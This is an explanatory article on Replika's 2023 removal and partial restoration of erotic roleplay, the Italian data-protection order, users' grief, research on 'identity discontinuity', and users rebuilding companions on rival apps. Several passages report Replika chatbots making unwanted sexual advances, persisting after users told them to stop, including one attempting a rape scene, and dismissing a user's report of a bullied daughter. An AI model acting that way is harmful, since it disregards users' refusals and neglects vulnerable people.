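# Replika users' move to rival companion apps after the 2023 removal of erotic roleplay

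## What Replika offered, and how erotic roleplay was removed

Replika is an app that gives each user an AI companion, a chatbot for a lasting personal relationship such as friendship or romance. The US company Luka develops and runs the app, and its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, led the company in 2023. At the start of February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of users in Italy. Later that month, Luka stopped Replika's chatbots from engaging in erotic roleplay (ERP), sexual scenes that a user and a chatbot act out in text. Many users grieved over the change, and some rebuilt their companions on rival apps. In late March, Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before 1 February.

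### From a memorial to a subscription

Kuyda had been working on chatbots for years when her friend Roman Mazurenko died after a car struck him in Moscow. She fed her text messages with him into a neural network and got a chatbot that imitated his writing. Replika followed about a year later, according to PC Gamer's *A chatbot with roots in a dead artist's memorial*. When it launched in 2017, it resembled a therapy app. Users messaged a cartoon egg and could pay extra for chats that, Kuyda said, clinical psychologists had designed. People began using it for sex almost immediately, according to the magazine feature *The Man of Your Dreams*. By 2020 Luka had added relationship options, voice calls and an augmented-reality mode that projected the chatbot's avatar into the user's room.

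Luka's staff had scripted most of Replika's early conversations, but by 2023 a language model generated 80 to 90 percent of them, Kuyda told Vice. Luka used a filter to stop the sexual replies because they came from the model and there was no script to delete. A filter is software that detects certain messages and makes the chatbot refuse or change the subject.

Basic chat was free. The paid version cost $19.99 a month, about $70 a year or $299.99 for life, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). Subscribers could set the relationship to friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. Luka advertised the spouse setting with the words "Exchange vows and roleplay married life". According to a news report excerpted by Longreads, one Norwegian woman "married" her chatbot, Max, by switching his status from "boyfriend" to "husband" and buying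 a wedding ring in the app's store. Roughly half of all users had a romantic relationship with their chatbot, as did a majority of subscribers.

The number of paying users is less certain. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, by the Reuters reporter Anna Tong, published in March 2023, gives Luka's own figures of 2 million total users and 250,000 paying subscribers, or one in eight. *The Man of Your Dreams* gives 2 million monthly users, of whom 5 percent, or 100,000, paid, and puts the previous year's income from paid features at $35 million. That works out to $350 per subscriber, which is more than either a year of monthly payments or the lifetime price. With 250,000 subscribers, the average falls to $140, so Luka's higher count is more plausible, though a subscriber count from one day never exactly matches a year's income.

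### How Luka sold erotic roleplay

Users engaged in ERP by typing actions as well as speech, often as stage directions between asterisks, and the chatbot replied in the same way. Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker in Denver, told Tong that his chatbot, Lily Rose, would write lines such as "I kiss you passionately" and that the exchanges would then become pornographic. It also sent him "selfies", computer-generated pictures of its nearly nude avatar. Luka began restricting ERP to paying subscribers around 2020, according to Roll to Disbelieve's *Strange course changes in Replika have users upset and confused*, a blog post by a long-standing user. But users told Vice in January 2023 that the free version also produced sexual chat, often when they had not asked for it.

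Luka's advertising was explicit. In late 2022, PC Gamer's reporter saw Replika ads on social media that promised "NSFW pics" (not suitable for work) and "hot roleplay". Other ads showed lonely people and implied that a subscription would bring them sexual fulfilment.

Artem Rodichev, who worked at Replika for seven years and headed its AI work, told Tong that sexting and roleplay were part of the business model. He said the company emphasised such content once it realised that doing so could raise subscriptions. Kuyda denied this, saying "We never promised any adult content" and that customers had started using the app on their own for conversations Luka had not built it for. She conceded that Luka had briefly advertised "NSFW" pictures while experimenting with "hot selfies", but she did not consider the pictures sexual because the avatars were not fully naked. A spokesperson told PC Gamer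 that a single, poorly executed ad about romance had run for less than two weeks.

Rodichev had left to run another chatbot company, Ex-human, and had something to gain from criticising his former employer. But the prices and the ads support much of what he said, and PC Gamer's reporter judged that the spokesperson had played down the number and reach of the ads. Kuyda's own account of the product's history also casts doubt on her denial. According to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, she said that Luka had noticed the turn to romance around 2018, had considered limiting it, and had let it continue because users reported that it eased loneliness. Luka therefore knew about the sexual use for years and charged for it. Rodichev and Kuyda disagree on whether it steered the chatbots towards sex in order to sell subscriptions,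 and there is only their word on its motive.

### The Italian order

The Garante enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in Italy. Its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed the order against Luka on 2 February 2023 under an urgency procedure, and the authority published it the next day. The order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), opens with press reports that journalists had tested Replika and found that it had no barrier for children and gave them "utterly inappropriate replies". The Garante then checked the sign-up process and found that Luka asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block users even if they said they were minors. The two main app stores rated Replika for people over 17, but Luka's terms of service excluded only children under 13 and asked those under 18 to get a parent's permission.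 The Garante also cited user reviews complaining of sexually inappropriate content, and it argued that an app marketed as a way to improve people's mood carried extra risks for emotionally fragile people.

The Garante handled all this as a data protection case. It found that Luka's privacy policy breached Article 13 of the GDPR, which sets out what a company must tell people about the use of their data, because the policy disclosed nothing about the use of children's data. Luka also could not rely on a contract as its legal ground for processing that data, since minors in Italy cannot conclude such contracts. The Garante listed further breaches of Articles 5, 6, 8, 9 and 25, which cover the principles of processing, its legal basis, children's consent, sensitive data and data protection by design.

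The order temporarily limited Luka's processing of the personal data of users in Italy, effective as soon as Luka received it. Luka had 20 days to report what it had done and to answer the findings. Vice and De Freitas and colleagues both describe the 20 days as a deadline for compliance, but Luka had to comply with the limitation immediately.

The Garante did not tell Luka to remove ERP, in Italy or anywhere else. Its order covered the whole service for people in Italy, including ordinary small talk, and required no change for people elsewhere. To comply, Luka blocked access from Italy through both its app and its website, and told the Garante in a letter of 3 March 2023 that it had done so promptly. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that later fined the company, summarises the letter.

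### The first weeks of February

In late January, users asked whether Luka meant to restrict romantic relationships. Kuyda reassured them: "It's an upgrade - we're not taking anything away!" The quotation comes from *replika your money or your wife* (2023), a blog post that accuses Kuyda of fraud. The post also claims that filtering began in January, before the Italian order, but gives no dated example of a refusal from that month.

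Other accounts place the start in early February. Vice wrote that users reported the change "shortly after" the Garante's announcement. Rob Brooks, in The Conversation's *I tried the Replika AI companion*, wrote that reports came from users in all countries within days of the announcement. De Freitas and colleagues date the update to 3 February. In Reddit forums about Replika, they counted 3,072 posts from the start of January to 2 February and 9,721 from then to the end of February. This increase makes a widespread removal in January unlikely, but it doesn't establish the exact day, because news of the Italian order would also have prompted posts.

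The filter may have been introduced before the order, but this is unproven. According to Roll to Disbelieve, when Luka restored ERP in March, it offered users the version of Replika from before 31 January. This implies that the company changed something two or three days before the order. The change may have been the filter, or it may equally have been part of the upgrade that Kuyda had been promising, since Luka was moving to a larger language model at about the same time.

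Some users got stock replies such as "let's change the subject" and "Let's do something we're both comfortable with". A Californian user told The Washington Post that his chatbot had answered "Can we talk about something else?" A researcher named Rocha, in the Annenberg School for Communication's *What is Real About Human-AI Relationships?*, described corporate-sounding scripts, sometimes with a legal tone, that varied with the trigger word. The filter also caught conversations that were not erotic. Because it worked on top of a model that still produced sexual advances, a chatbot could start a sexual scene and then refuse to continue when the user responded.

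Luka announced none of this beforehand. On 3 February a Reddit account that claimed to be Kuyda's addressed only the advertising, saying that the campaigns had stopped and that "the test was unfortunate". In the second week of the month the same account wrote of "additional safety measures and filters" but did not mention ERP. The first explicit statement came from outside the company. By 11 February an administrator of a Facebook group for Replika users had posted a message that, she wrote, Luka had asked the group to deliver. Roll to Disbelieve quotes the message as saying "ERP will not be returning." On 12 February Kuyda wrote on Reddit that the filters "are here to stay", according to Know Your Meme, which quotes part of the post. In another passage, which *replika your money or your wife* reproduces, she wrote that it was impossible to keep users safe while giving them access to unfiltered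 models.

Even then the chatbots' behaviour kept changing. In the middle of the month, users noticed that the chatbots had regained some responsiveness. Vice's reporters found that their Replika mostly deflected requests for sex on a Tuesday but proposed a make-out session the next day. A spokesperson told PC Gamer that Luka had found and fixed several bugs in the new filters.

### The dispute over the cause

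Kuyda told Tong that the decision had nothing to do with the Italian ban or with pressure from investors. She said she had felt a need to set safety and ethical standards and wanted to draw the line at "PG-13 romance". She had already said that the filters were in development long before the ban.

The first evidence that the Garante's order led Luka to remove ERP is the timing. The Decoder called the link obvious and suggested that Luka feared fines in the tens of millions if other European regulators followed Italy under the same law. De Freitas and colleagues state without qualification that Luka removed ERP "in response". But what Luka did doesn't match what the Garante required. Luka blocked Italy, and if it wanted only to comply, it could have left ERP in place for paying adults elsewhere.

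Luka's correspondence with the Garante is better evidence than timing, and it counts against Kuyda's account. In its letter of 3 March, the company listed stronger moderation of inappropriate content among the steps it was taking to carry out the authority's requests, and on 31 March it cited its limits on sexual conversations in the same way. Luka can hardly have regarded the filter and the order as unrelated while it was presenting one to the regulator as a response to the other. But companies like to present whatever they have done as compliance, so the evidence shows that the filter came after the order, not that the order prompted it.

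The evidence that investors influenced the change is only circumstantial. Andrew Artz, an investor at the fund Dark Arts, told Tong that many prominent venture capitalists avoid pornography because they fear for their reputations. Two investors sat on Replika's board, Sven Strohband of Khosla Ventures and Scott Stanford of ACME Capital, and neither answered her questions about the change. The theory that Apple or Google objected has even less support. It was one of several guesses among users, who also speculated about a planned sale of the company and a separate app for romance.

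Complaints about sexually aggressive chatbots are much better documented. Vice had reported in January that Replikas were making advances to people who did not want them, and one man said that his had tried to act out a rape scene after he told it to stop. The Washington Post described the update as coming "amid complaints" of this kind, and they match the reason Kuyda gave. Such complaints explain why Luka would filter unwanted advances better than why it would also block erotic roleplay for willing subscribers, although a crude filter could not have told the two apart. This explanation is compatible with the Italian order having played a part, because the Garante had relied on similar complaints in the press and in app store reviews. Luka could have planned a filter in response to users' complaints, then hurried or widened it when a regulator took them up. That sequence would fit both Kuyda's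 claim that planning began earlier and the letters to the Garante, but no internal document from Luka has confirmed it.

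## How users reacted, and what Luka restored

Luka gave no explanation when users first encountered the filter, and many of them described the change as a death or a rejection. Butterworth had started using Replika during the pandemic, when he was lonely at home after temporarily closing his leatherworking business. After three years with his chatbot, Lily Rose, he had "married" it in the app. "Lily Rose is a shell of her former self," he told Tong in March. He sometimes saw glimpses of the old companion before it turned cold again, which he put down to code updates. His wife had allowed the relationship because she didn't take it seriously. He found the isolation hardest: "How do I tell anyone around me about how I'm grieving?" On an internet forum he met a Californian woman who was mourning her own chatbot, and the two began to roleplay with each other by text.

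Andrew McCarroll had started using Replika, with his wife's blessing, while she was ill. "It feels like they basically lobotomized my Replika," he told Tong. "The person I knew is gone." T.J. Arriaga, a 40-year-old musician, had talked to his chatbot, Phaedra, about his divorce and about scattering the ashes of his mother and sister. He told The Washington Post that he recognised "that feeling of loss again" when Phaedra turned down his advances in February. Tine Wagner, a homemaker in Germany, called AI "a sophisticated word generator", but she still felt lost when her conversations with her companion, Aiden, became "sanitized". She deleted him after a few days.

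After users read the Facebook announcement that ERP would not return, moderators of the main Replika forum on Reddit posted support resources, including links to suicide hotlines, according to Vice's *'It's Hurting Like Hell'*. "It's like losing a best friend," one user wrote. The links show how seriously the moderators took such posts, but not how many people were in danger. Kuyda told The Washington Post that she had not expected such an intense reaction, but that the people affected were a "vocal minority". Press interviews can't establish whether she was right, since reporters look for the people most affected.

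### Why users spoke of a changed personality

Many users had relied on their companions for more than sex. The Norwegian woman who had "married" Max said the chatbot had helped her manage lifelong social anxiety, depression and panic attacks, according to Longreads. Another user told Vice that Replika was "so much more than the NSFW aspect".

The filter replaced some replies with stock refusals in corporate language, which also made the chatbots seem to change character. Replika's chatbots tend to pick up a user's typing style, including slang and typos. Arelí Rocha, a doctoral student at the Annenberg School for Communication, read several years of discussion in the Replika forum on Reddit and found that users experienced the chatbots as most human when their messages were specific, playful and affectionate. The refusals had none of those qualities, so even if there were only a few, they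 sounded like someone else.

The filter may not have caused all of the change. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of the free version also complained of altered personalities, although Luka officially reserved ERP for subscribers. Luka was introducing a larger language model, which could have changed ordinary conversation too. Nobody outside the company has separated the effects of the filter from those of the new model.

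Other users concluded that their companion was still there but that Luka was interrupting it with scripted messages. Rocha found people advising one another to be "gentle" with their Replikas and to reassure them that these messages were not their fault. A Reddit user quoted by PC Gamer took a bleaker view, addressing the companion as "a brain damaged husk Luka keeps alive to lure me back".

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) analysed posts from five Reddit forums about AI companions in *"Death" of a Chatbot* and found that users there also separated the companion from the company. Users who thought a change was reversible tended to get stuck in repeated attempts to fix it, while those who ended the relationship themselves showed more closure. The researchers connect this with "ambiguous loss", a term from grief psychology for losing someone who is neither fully present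 nor fully gone. The posts cover several apps and many kinds of ending, so the findings are not specific to the Replika episode, but the pattern fits Butterworth's weeks of watching for the old Lily Rose.

### The reaction on Reddit

To measure the reaction, De Freitas and colleagues downloaded every archived post from January and February 2023 in Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. This gave them 12,793 posts by 3,784 users. They divided the posts at 3 February, which they treated as the date of the update, and used two language models to label the tone and main emotion of each post.

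Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and positive ones from 24 to 60. Much of this reflected a rise in total posts, from 93 a day to 374. The share of posts that were negative, a better measure of how the mood changed than the count, rose from about 25 percent to 38 percent. For the rest of February, that share stayed above its earlier level on every day but one.

To rule out a seasonal pattern, the researchers looked at the same weeks of 2022. The average daily share of negative posts fell by 1 percentage point that year, compared with a rise of 11 points in 2023. They also checked an ordinary Replika update from June 2023, after which the share fell by 4 points. So neither the time of year nor a general dislike of updates explains the February reaction.

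Two of the researchers read 100 posts that the software had classed as sad and found explicit sadness in 65. In 60, the writer linked the sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 to its total loss. The software therefore probably overcounted sad posts, but the sadness people did express was nearly always about their companion. Posts classed as joyful also increased, mainly because of jokes, irony, nostalgia and tips for getting round the filter.

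The researchers also searched for phrases related to mental health, such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone". Matching posts rose from 4 (0.13 percent) to 63 (0.65 percent). They also read 100 posts on subjects such as depression. In 34 of these the writer explicitly described mental health struggles, and 32 blamed changes in their Replika. Many of the people posting were grieving, but they had also paid for a feature Luka had removed. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, about five times the number that matched the mental health phrases.

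People who post in a forum about an app are not typical of its users, and those with a grievance have more reason to post. The figures therefore show that the mood of the forums changed sharply, but not what share of Replika's 2 million users was distressed. Kuyda could have been right about the minority. The "after" period also includes reactions to the Italian order, which became public on the same day. The data on the removal stop at the end of February, so they can't show how long the distress lasted or whether the later restoration relieved it.

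### Identity discontinuity

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the grief to what they call identity discontinuity, the user's sense that the companion is no longer the same one after an update. The idea comes from research on how people judge whether someone is still the same person, which found that they gave more weight to moral character and personality than to memory, including when they judged relatives with dementia. On this account, users can feel that a companion has been replaced even if the app keeps its name, face and chat history.

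The researchers first surveyed 101 people from Replika forums, who rated their relationship with the chatbot as closer and more satisfying than the one with a close friend, though less so than with a close family member. In a second survey, 120 users imagined losing various things for good. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated how much they expected to mourn their Replika at 64, a pet at 75 and a favourite brand at 47. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing their Replika, so Replika stood out specifically in how much they expected to mourn it. Both samples probably lean towards devoted users, and Kuyda helped to post the second survey on Replika's official channels.

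Another survey by the same group, shortly after the update, found that users who felt more strongly that their companion's identity had changed also reported more mourning and worse mental health, according to the review article *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* This is a correlation, and distressed people may be quicker to perceive such a change.

To test cause and effect, De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 320 users of various AI companion apps. Each participant imagined that the company had updated their app that day. The researchers told half the participants that the companion thought and acted as before, and the other half that it had lost interest in deep interactions, rejected their attempts to hang out and was cold towards them. Within each half, some participants also read that users could return to the original companion. All participants then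 rated how much they agreed with statements about mourning.

| Imagined update | Mourning without an option to revert | Mourning with an option to revert |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The researchers assigned the scenarios at random, so the coldness must have caused the higher scores. When the companion had turned cold, the option to revert lowered mourning scores by about 12 points, but they were still far above the 16.2 of people who had the same option and an unchanged companion. Among participants whose companion had not changed, however, the option raised mourning. The researchers suggest that it made these participants suspect a hidden difference.

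The evidence for identity discontinuity as the mechanism is weaker. Participants rated discontinuity and mourning in the same questionnaire, and the two ratings rose together, but the researchers did not vary discontinuity independently. They had predicted that the option of going back would soften the grief of people who already felt that their companion was gone. After seeing the data, they concluded that it made people less likely to feel that their companion was gone, and they changed their statistical model to match.

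In another experiment, with 302 users, the mourning score was 21 when users imagined that their companion's language skills had improved, and 14 when they imagined no change. It was 40 when the improved companion could also talk to thousands of people at once and be in love with hundreds of them. An upgrade can therefore feel like a loss too. This matters for Replika because Luka was upgrading its model while it filtered the replies.

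Participants in the coldness experiment were responding to an imagined event. Most thought of their companion as a friend, and 77 percent had no subscription, so they had less at stake than someone like Butterworth. The experiment makes it plausible that Luka's update caused the grief on Reddit, but the size of the effect in real life is unknown.

### Later research on the same update

In 2026 the group published a version of the work in *Nature Human Behaviour* that compared the Replika change with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes set off a backlash. According to De Freitas's (2026) review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the Replika posts contained more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more talk of having lost the companion entirely. After both updates, signs of poor mental health were more common in posts by people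 who described the chatbot as someone they were attached to. The comparison suggests that a product built for relationships produces a stronger sense of loss, but the changes themselves also differed, since OpenAI had replaced a model and Luka had blocked a kind of intimacy.

Smaller studies have recorded how individuals experienced the change. One, reported by The Debrief, collected detailed written answers from 29 people aged 16 to 72 who used Replika as a romantic partner. Its researchers described the period after the removal as "relational turbulence", a term for upheaval within a couple. *I tell him everything that I do*, by Henriksen, Asadi and colleagues, analysed 111 Reddit threads from 2023 and 2024 and found that users reacted to unexpected changes as if a real companion had betrayed or abandoned them. Such studies can't establish how common the feeling was, but they show that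 people were still describing updates in these terms a year later.

Replika's chatbots had also harmed users before the filter, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) document in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*. They collected 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts that users shared on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023, and classed about 29 percent as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot. Sexual misconduct, mostly unwanted advances, made up 1,678 cases, or 16 percent of the harmful ones. Some chatbots persisted after the user told them to stop. Users choose which conversations to post, so these percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, but the cases show that some people had good reason to want a filter.

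Zhang and colleagues also counted dismissive replies as a harm. In one example, a user said their daughter was being bullied, and the chatbot changed the subject, saying it was Monday. By that standard, Luka's filter risked replacing one harm with another, because it protected some users from sexual advances by making the chatbot dismiss others.

### The restoration of 24 March

On 24 March 2023, six days after Tong's article appeared, Kuyda announced on Facebook and Reddit that Luka would bring ERP back for some users. She accepted their description of the update, writing that the common thread in their stories was that "your Replika changed, its personality was gone". She said the only way to make up for the loss was to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were". In February she had said that the filters would stay, but she now offered the earlier version to legacy users,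 meaning anyone who had opened an account before 1 February 2023.

Eligible users had to switch back to the older version themselves, and Butterworth did so on Saturday. He told Reuters, in a report Inquirer published as *AI chatbot company Replika restores erotic roleplay for some users*, that Lily Rose was instantly sexual again and that "it feels wonderful to have her back." But he was already worried that the developers would forget the old version and leave Lily Rose "an obsolete model".

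On the Saturday, Kuyda said that a "low single-digit percent" of eligible users had gone back. This seems to support her remark about a vocal minority, though the option was only a day old and many account holders may not have heard of it. Two percent, for example, would be 40,000 people if she counted all 2 million users as eligible, but 5,000 if she counted only the 250,000 subscribers.

Luka did not offer this choice to people who had joined since 1 February. Instead, it planned to offer them a separate app for romantic relationships, and Kuyda wrote that the company was consulting relationship experts and psychologists, according to Motherboard, Vice's technology section. Users in Italy still had no access to Replika. Wagner had deleted Aiden weeks earlier, and others had already taken their companions to rival apps.

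It is unclear whether the restored companions felt the same to most of the users who switched. Butterworth was delighted, but that was one man's first impression, and De Freitas and colleagues have no Reddit data from the weeks after the announcement. In their experiment, participants who read that they could revert still mourned, which gives some reason to expect a partial recovery. But these participants only read about the option, whereas legacy users could actually go back and see whether they recognised their companion.

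### What Luka told the Garante

On 31 March, a week after the announcement, Luka wrote to ask the Garante to lift the Italian order. According to Garante Privacy's summary of the letter, Luka listed among its protective measures that it had limited sexual and other adult conversations to users who were active on 1 February, excluding new users. Kuyda had just presented this same arrangement to users as giving them their partners back. Both descriptions were accurate, since the arrangement was more restrictive than what users had in January but less restrictive than what they had in mid-March.

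The cut-off was a weak way to protect children because it sorted people by when they had joined rather than by age. In the same letter, Luka reported that every sign-up page now asked for a date of birth. But legacy users had joined earlier, when the app did not ask for one, according to the Garante. Kuyda partly disputed this, telling The Washington Post that Replika had had some form of age verification since 2018.

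The letter shows that by the end of March Luka was using its limit on ERP to try to get the Italian ban lifted. It does not show why Luka first imposed the limit, so it does not disprove Kuyda's claim that the ban had nothing to do with the February decision. The restoration casts more doubt on her explanation that the filter was an ethical standard, because within weeks Luka had waived that standard for everyone with an old enough account.

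In June Luka went further and committed to offering no sexual conversations in Italy once the service reopened there, only a free version and a paid one with romantic content. Eight days later the Garante set its conditions for reopening. It required age checks, a clearer privacy policy and a way for users to report inappropriate replies, but it did not require Luka to withhold ERP from adults. In February, too, Luka may have done more than the authority asked, in which case the order would have influenced the filter without requiring it.

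## Where users went, and how they rebuilt their companions

Some users left Replika before Luka offered the old version back on 24 March. The earliest dated traces of their move are Reddit posts. People were posting in r/ReplikaRefuge by 16 February, four days after Kuyda wrote that the filters would stay. They were posting in r/Replika_uncensored by 23 February, in r/ReplikaLovers by 24 February, and in a forum for the rival app Paradot by 28 February.

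In *Technically Love*, Chang, Huh-Yoo and Razi (2026) collected Reddit posts from 2017 to 2025 in which people disclosed a romantic or sexual relationship with a chatbot. Replika users already had alternatives to the main forum before the removal, since r/UnofficialReplika has a post from 2019 and r/replikaunplugged has one from September 2022. The earliest collected posts from three more Replika forums fall within nine days of one another in February 2023, which suggests that the removal prompted these forums. However, the forums may be older than their earliest collected posts.

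People who complained about restrictions often asked for or recommended another app. Most recommendations were based on looser moderation and more freedom for erotic chat, according to Chang and colleagues. Their software assigned each post to a single topic, and it placed 123 posts from eight forums under alternative apps and comparisons. Those forums included r/Replika_uncensored and r/replikaunplugged but not the main forum, r/replika. Another topic, feature limits and migration, had 137 posts from ten forums, including r/replika. Users therefore also discussed leaving on r/replika, but in this small sample they compared the alternatives on other forums.

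### The rival apps

Five rival apps come up in connection with the move: Paradot, Soulmate, Nomi, Kindroid and Chai. Paradot is the only one the Reddit posts place in February 2023. One user wrote that Paradot had an advantage over Replika because its avatar noticed when someone opened the app and started a conversation. Another was "deeply in love" with a Paradot husband. Neither post has a published date, but they show that people used Paradot for romance and compared it with Replika.

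Soulmate, which offered text chat and voice calls, is the rival app with the best evidence of arrivals from Replika. Insider reported that many of its users had come over after Luka suspended ERP, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*, which retells Insider's interviews. The newsletter *What Happens When Chatbots End* adds that Soulmate made it easy to import details from Replika chats, but does not explain how the import worked. If so, Soulmate's developers were catering to people who already had a companion. The earliest post from Soulmate's forum in Chang and colleagues' data dates from 2 May, though the app may well have opened before that.

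Nomi's forum first appears on 11 August. By then legacy users had been able to restore ERP for more than four months, so anyone who left Replika for Nomi that late either had another reason or had joined Replika too recently to qualify. Some posts in Nomi's forum fall under the migration topic, but the published data do not show which apps their writers had left.

Chang and colleagues' final data include no forum for Kindroid or Chai, so there are no comparable dates for either app. Al-Sibai reports that both took in Soulmate users in the autumn of 2023. Kindroid asked users to write a backstory for their chatbot, which made it easy to bring in an existing character. Chai seems to have been loosely moderated. One poster wrote that the first character they chatted with there had presented itself as a paedophile. The poster asked whether anyone knew a good alternative.

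Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, was much larger than any app that Replika users are known to have moved to. Tong reported that it had 65 million visits in January 2023, up from under 10,000 several months earlier. That growth came before Luka removed ERP, so Replika users can't have caused it. Character.AI was also a poor substitute for ERP on Replika, because it had its own filter. One user complained that they could have sex with their chatbot a month earlier and now could not even kiss her neck.

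### How users rebuilt a companion

Users who wanted to keep the same companion tried to move its persona, meaning the name, character, history and way of speaking they recognised it by. Rebuilding a persona on another app from saved chats, descriptions or prompts is called porting.

Users who wanted to rebuild a companion first needed a record of it. Lopez Torres (2024) interviewed Replika users in the spring of 2022 and again a year later for a doctoral dissertation, *Authenticity In The Age Of AI*. Many hoped to recreate their companions elsewhere one day, but the app did not let them download their companion's data, so they had to put together their own record. One argued that Luka had a moral obligation to provide a backup, so that users could train another program on it if Replika went down.

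Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people used summaries of the companion's character, exported chat logs, personality prompts and snapshots of its memory to rebuild their companions. Users also interviewed the companion while it still worked and saved the answers. They then entered this material in the new app, for example as a backstory in Kindroid. On a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, it could go into the custom instructions, which the model takes into account in every conversation. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), a study of people with companions on ChatGPT, describes participants moving to other services by copying long memory logs and custom instructions.

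Many users then had to coach the chatbot. One participant in the same study repeated particular phrases and shared emotional cues after every update to "re-establish continuity" with the companion. Users can do the same on a new app by correcting replies that sound wrong and repeating old jokes until the chatbot picks them up.

None of this moves the language model, which the company keeps. A model's manner of writing comes mainly from its training, and the saved text only describes to a different model how it should behave. Users can tell the new chatbot that it once "married" them, but it receives this as a line in a description, without the months of conversation behind it. Habits of speech are even harder to transfer, because a summary such as "playful and affectionate" leaves out most of the slang and typos that a Replika had picked up from its user. Users also left behind the personality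 traits and clothes they had bought in Replika's store.

In early 2023 some Replika users could switch to a more capable model, which Luka called "Advanced AI", while keeping the same companion. Most of the participants who tried it told Lopez Torres that it drastically changed their companion's personality, and one compared it to talking to customer service. Users who changed both model and app should therefore have expected at least as large a difference. But in February the alternative was a Replika that kept refusing them, and an imperfect copy on another app may have seemed closer to the original companion.

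Later users reported partial success. A participant in *Large Language Lovers* moved a companion from ChatGPT to Grok, xAI's chatbot, and found that the companion still said the same things, "maybe a little less poetic". Others doubted that a transfer would preserve the companion's identity, including one who felt that the relationship on ChatGPT had developed organically. These people were using more capable models than any available in 2023, so their results are probably better than those of the first people to leave Replika.

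### The belief that a companion can move

Porting a companion to another app only makes sense to someone who thinks the companion is separate from the app. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found this belief among many of the users they studied in *"Death" of a Chatbot*. They collected 830,448 posts, including 156,666 from r/Replika. Removing deleted and empty posts left 307,717. Two researchers read 500 of these and agreed that 50 were about the end or disruption of a relationship with a chatbot. They then used a language model to find more.

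The model flagged 86,551 posts, or 28 percent, nearly three times the share the researchers had found by hand, so many of the flagged posts were probably irrelevant. This matters little for the findings, because the researchers based them on about 800 posts that they analysed by hand in rounds until two rounds in a row turned up nothing new. The method is good for finding out how people think about a loss, but it can't show how common each way of thinking is.

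One user wrote, "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid." Another, with the chatbot's agreement, planned to review their entire chat history to transfer the "essence" of its personality. A small minority did not separate the companion from the model. One user with an "AI family" on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, concluded that a newer model would have the family's memories but not be the same beings. That view is closer to how the technology works, though it leaves open whether a good enough copy should count as the same companion.

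The belief also gave people a reason to stay. Lopez Torres interviewed a few users who saw their companion as somehow independent of Luka and kept paying out of loyalty to it. One had seen another long-standing supporter on Reddit go "on to something else", and was determined not to do that to his own Replika. In a small study reported by PsyPost, users saw the chatbot as a fellow victim of the censorship, which seemed to strengthen their bond with it.

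According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who thought a change could be undone got trapped in repeated attempts at repair, including porting their companions. One user repeatedly fed archived conversations and letters into a chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again", and called this an addiction. People who saw the loss as final were more likely to reflect on it and move on, sometimes to a different companion.

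The evidence for this contrast is mixed. The study's summary table lists repeated repair as a frequent response in all seven patterns, including losses that users considered permanent and endings that users chose themselves. People who believe in a fix are also more likely to post asking for help, while someone who ports a companion successfully on the first evening has little reason to write about it. The study shows that porting can become part of a painful cycle, but not that it usually does.

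### The closure of Soulmate

In late September 2023, Soulmate's users learned that they had about a week left with their companions. The company that owned the app had been sold and was closing it, apparently for business reasons. Soulmate had only a few thousand active users, according to Al-Sibai. Those who had come from Replika had now lost a companion to a company's decision twice in eight months. They had escaped Luka's filter by moving to a much smaller business that turned out to be less stable. Luka had announced nothing before its filter appeared, but Soulmate's users had enough warning to save their companions' personas.

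Jaime Banks, who studies human-machine communication at Syracuse University, ran a study that week. She noticed users discussing the closure online, got ethics approval within about a day and posted a request for participants in their forum, according to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* In the days before and after the shutdown, 58 users answered open-ended questions about the loss, what they had decided to do and how they were coping. Most experienced it as a death, literal or metaphorical. They did not think the chatbot was a person, and Banks summed up their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are".

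Most of the 58 participants coped by capturing their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform. This is the clearest evidence that moving a companion was a common response, at least among committed users. But Banks recruited through a forum where people were already discussing what to do, so her participants probably knew more about the alternatives than a typical user. And because they answered within days of the closure, the study can't show how many recreated companions lasted.

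Mike Hepp, a married man whose wife knew about his companion, Sam, was one of the Soulmate users who moved. When he learned that the app was closing, he asked Sam a series of questions, which he later used to create an imitation of her in Kindroid. In the backstory he wrote, a hurricane had destroyed the Soulmate developers' offices in Florida, and he had gone looking for Sam and found her inside Kindroid. "She really has picked up where we left off," he told Insider. The backstory explained why Sam was in a new app, which may have made any differences easier to accept.

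Another user, who went by Hilary Coyote, asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate him elsewhere. The chatbot told her not to, and she followed its advice. Instead, she set up a support group on Zoom and held her own ritual to mourn him the day before the app closed. Many of Banks's participants also decided with their companions what to do, and in *Large Language Lovers* many people said that theirs had encouraged the move. Users treated these replies as the companion's wishes, though they came from a language model continuing a conversation and the user's own hopes may have shaped them.

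### How many people left

None of these studies counted the people who left Replika, and the available figures give only a rough sense of scale. If Soulmate had 5,000 active users when it closed, at the upper end of "a few thousand", and all of them had come from Replika, they would have equalled 2 percent of Replika's 250,000 subscribers, or 0.25 percent of its 2 million users. The real share was lower, since only "many" of Soulmate's users had come from Replika. But this estimate leaves out everyone who went to another app, or who tried Soulmate and gave it up before September.

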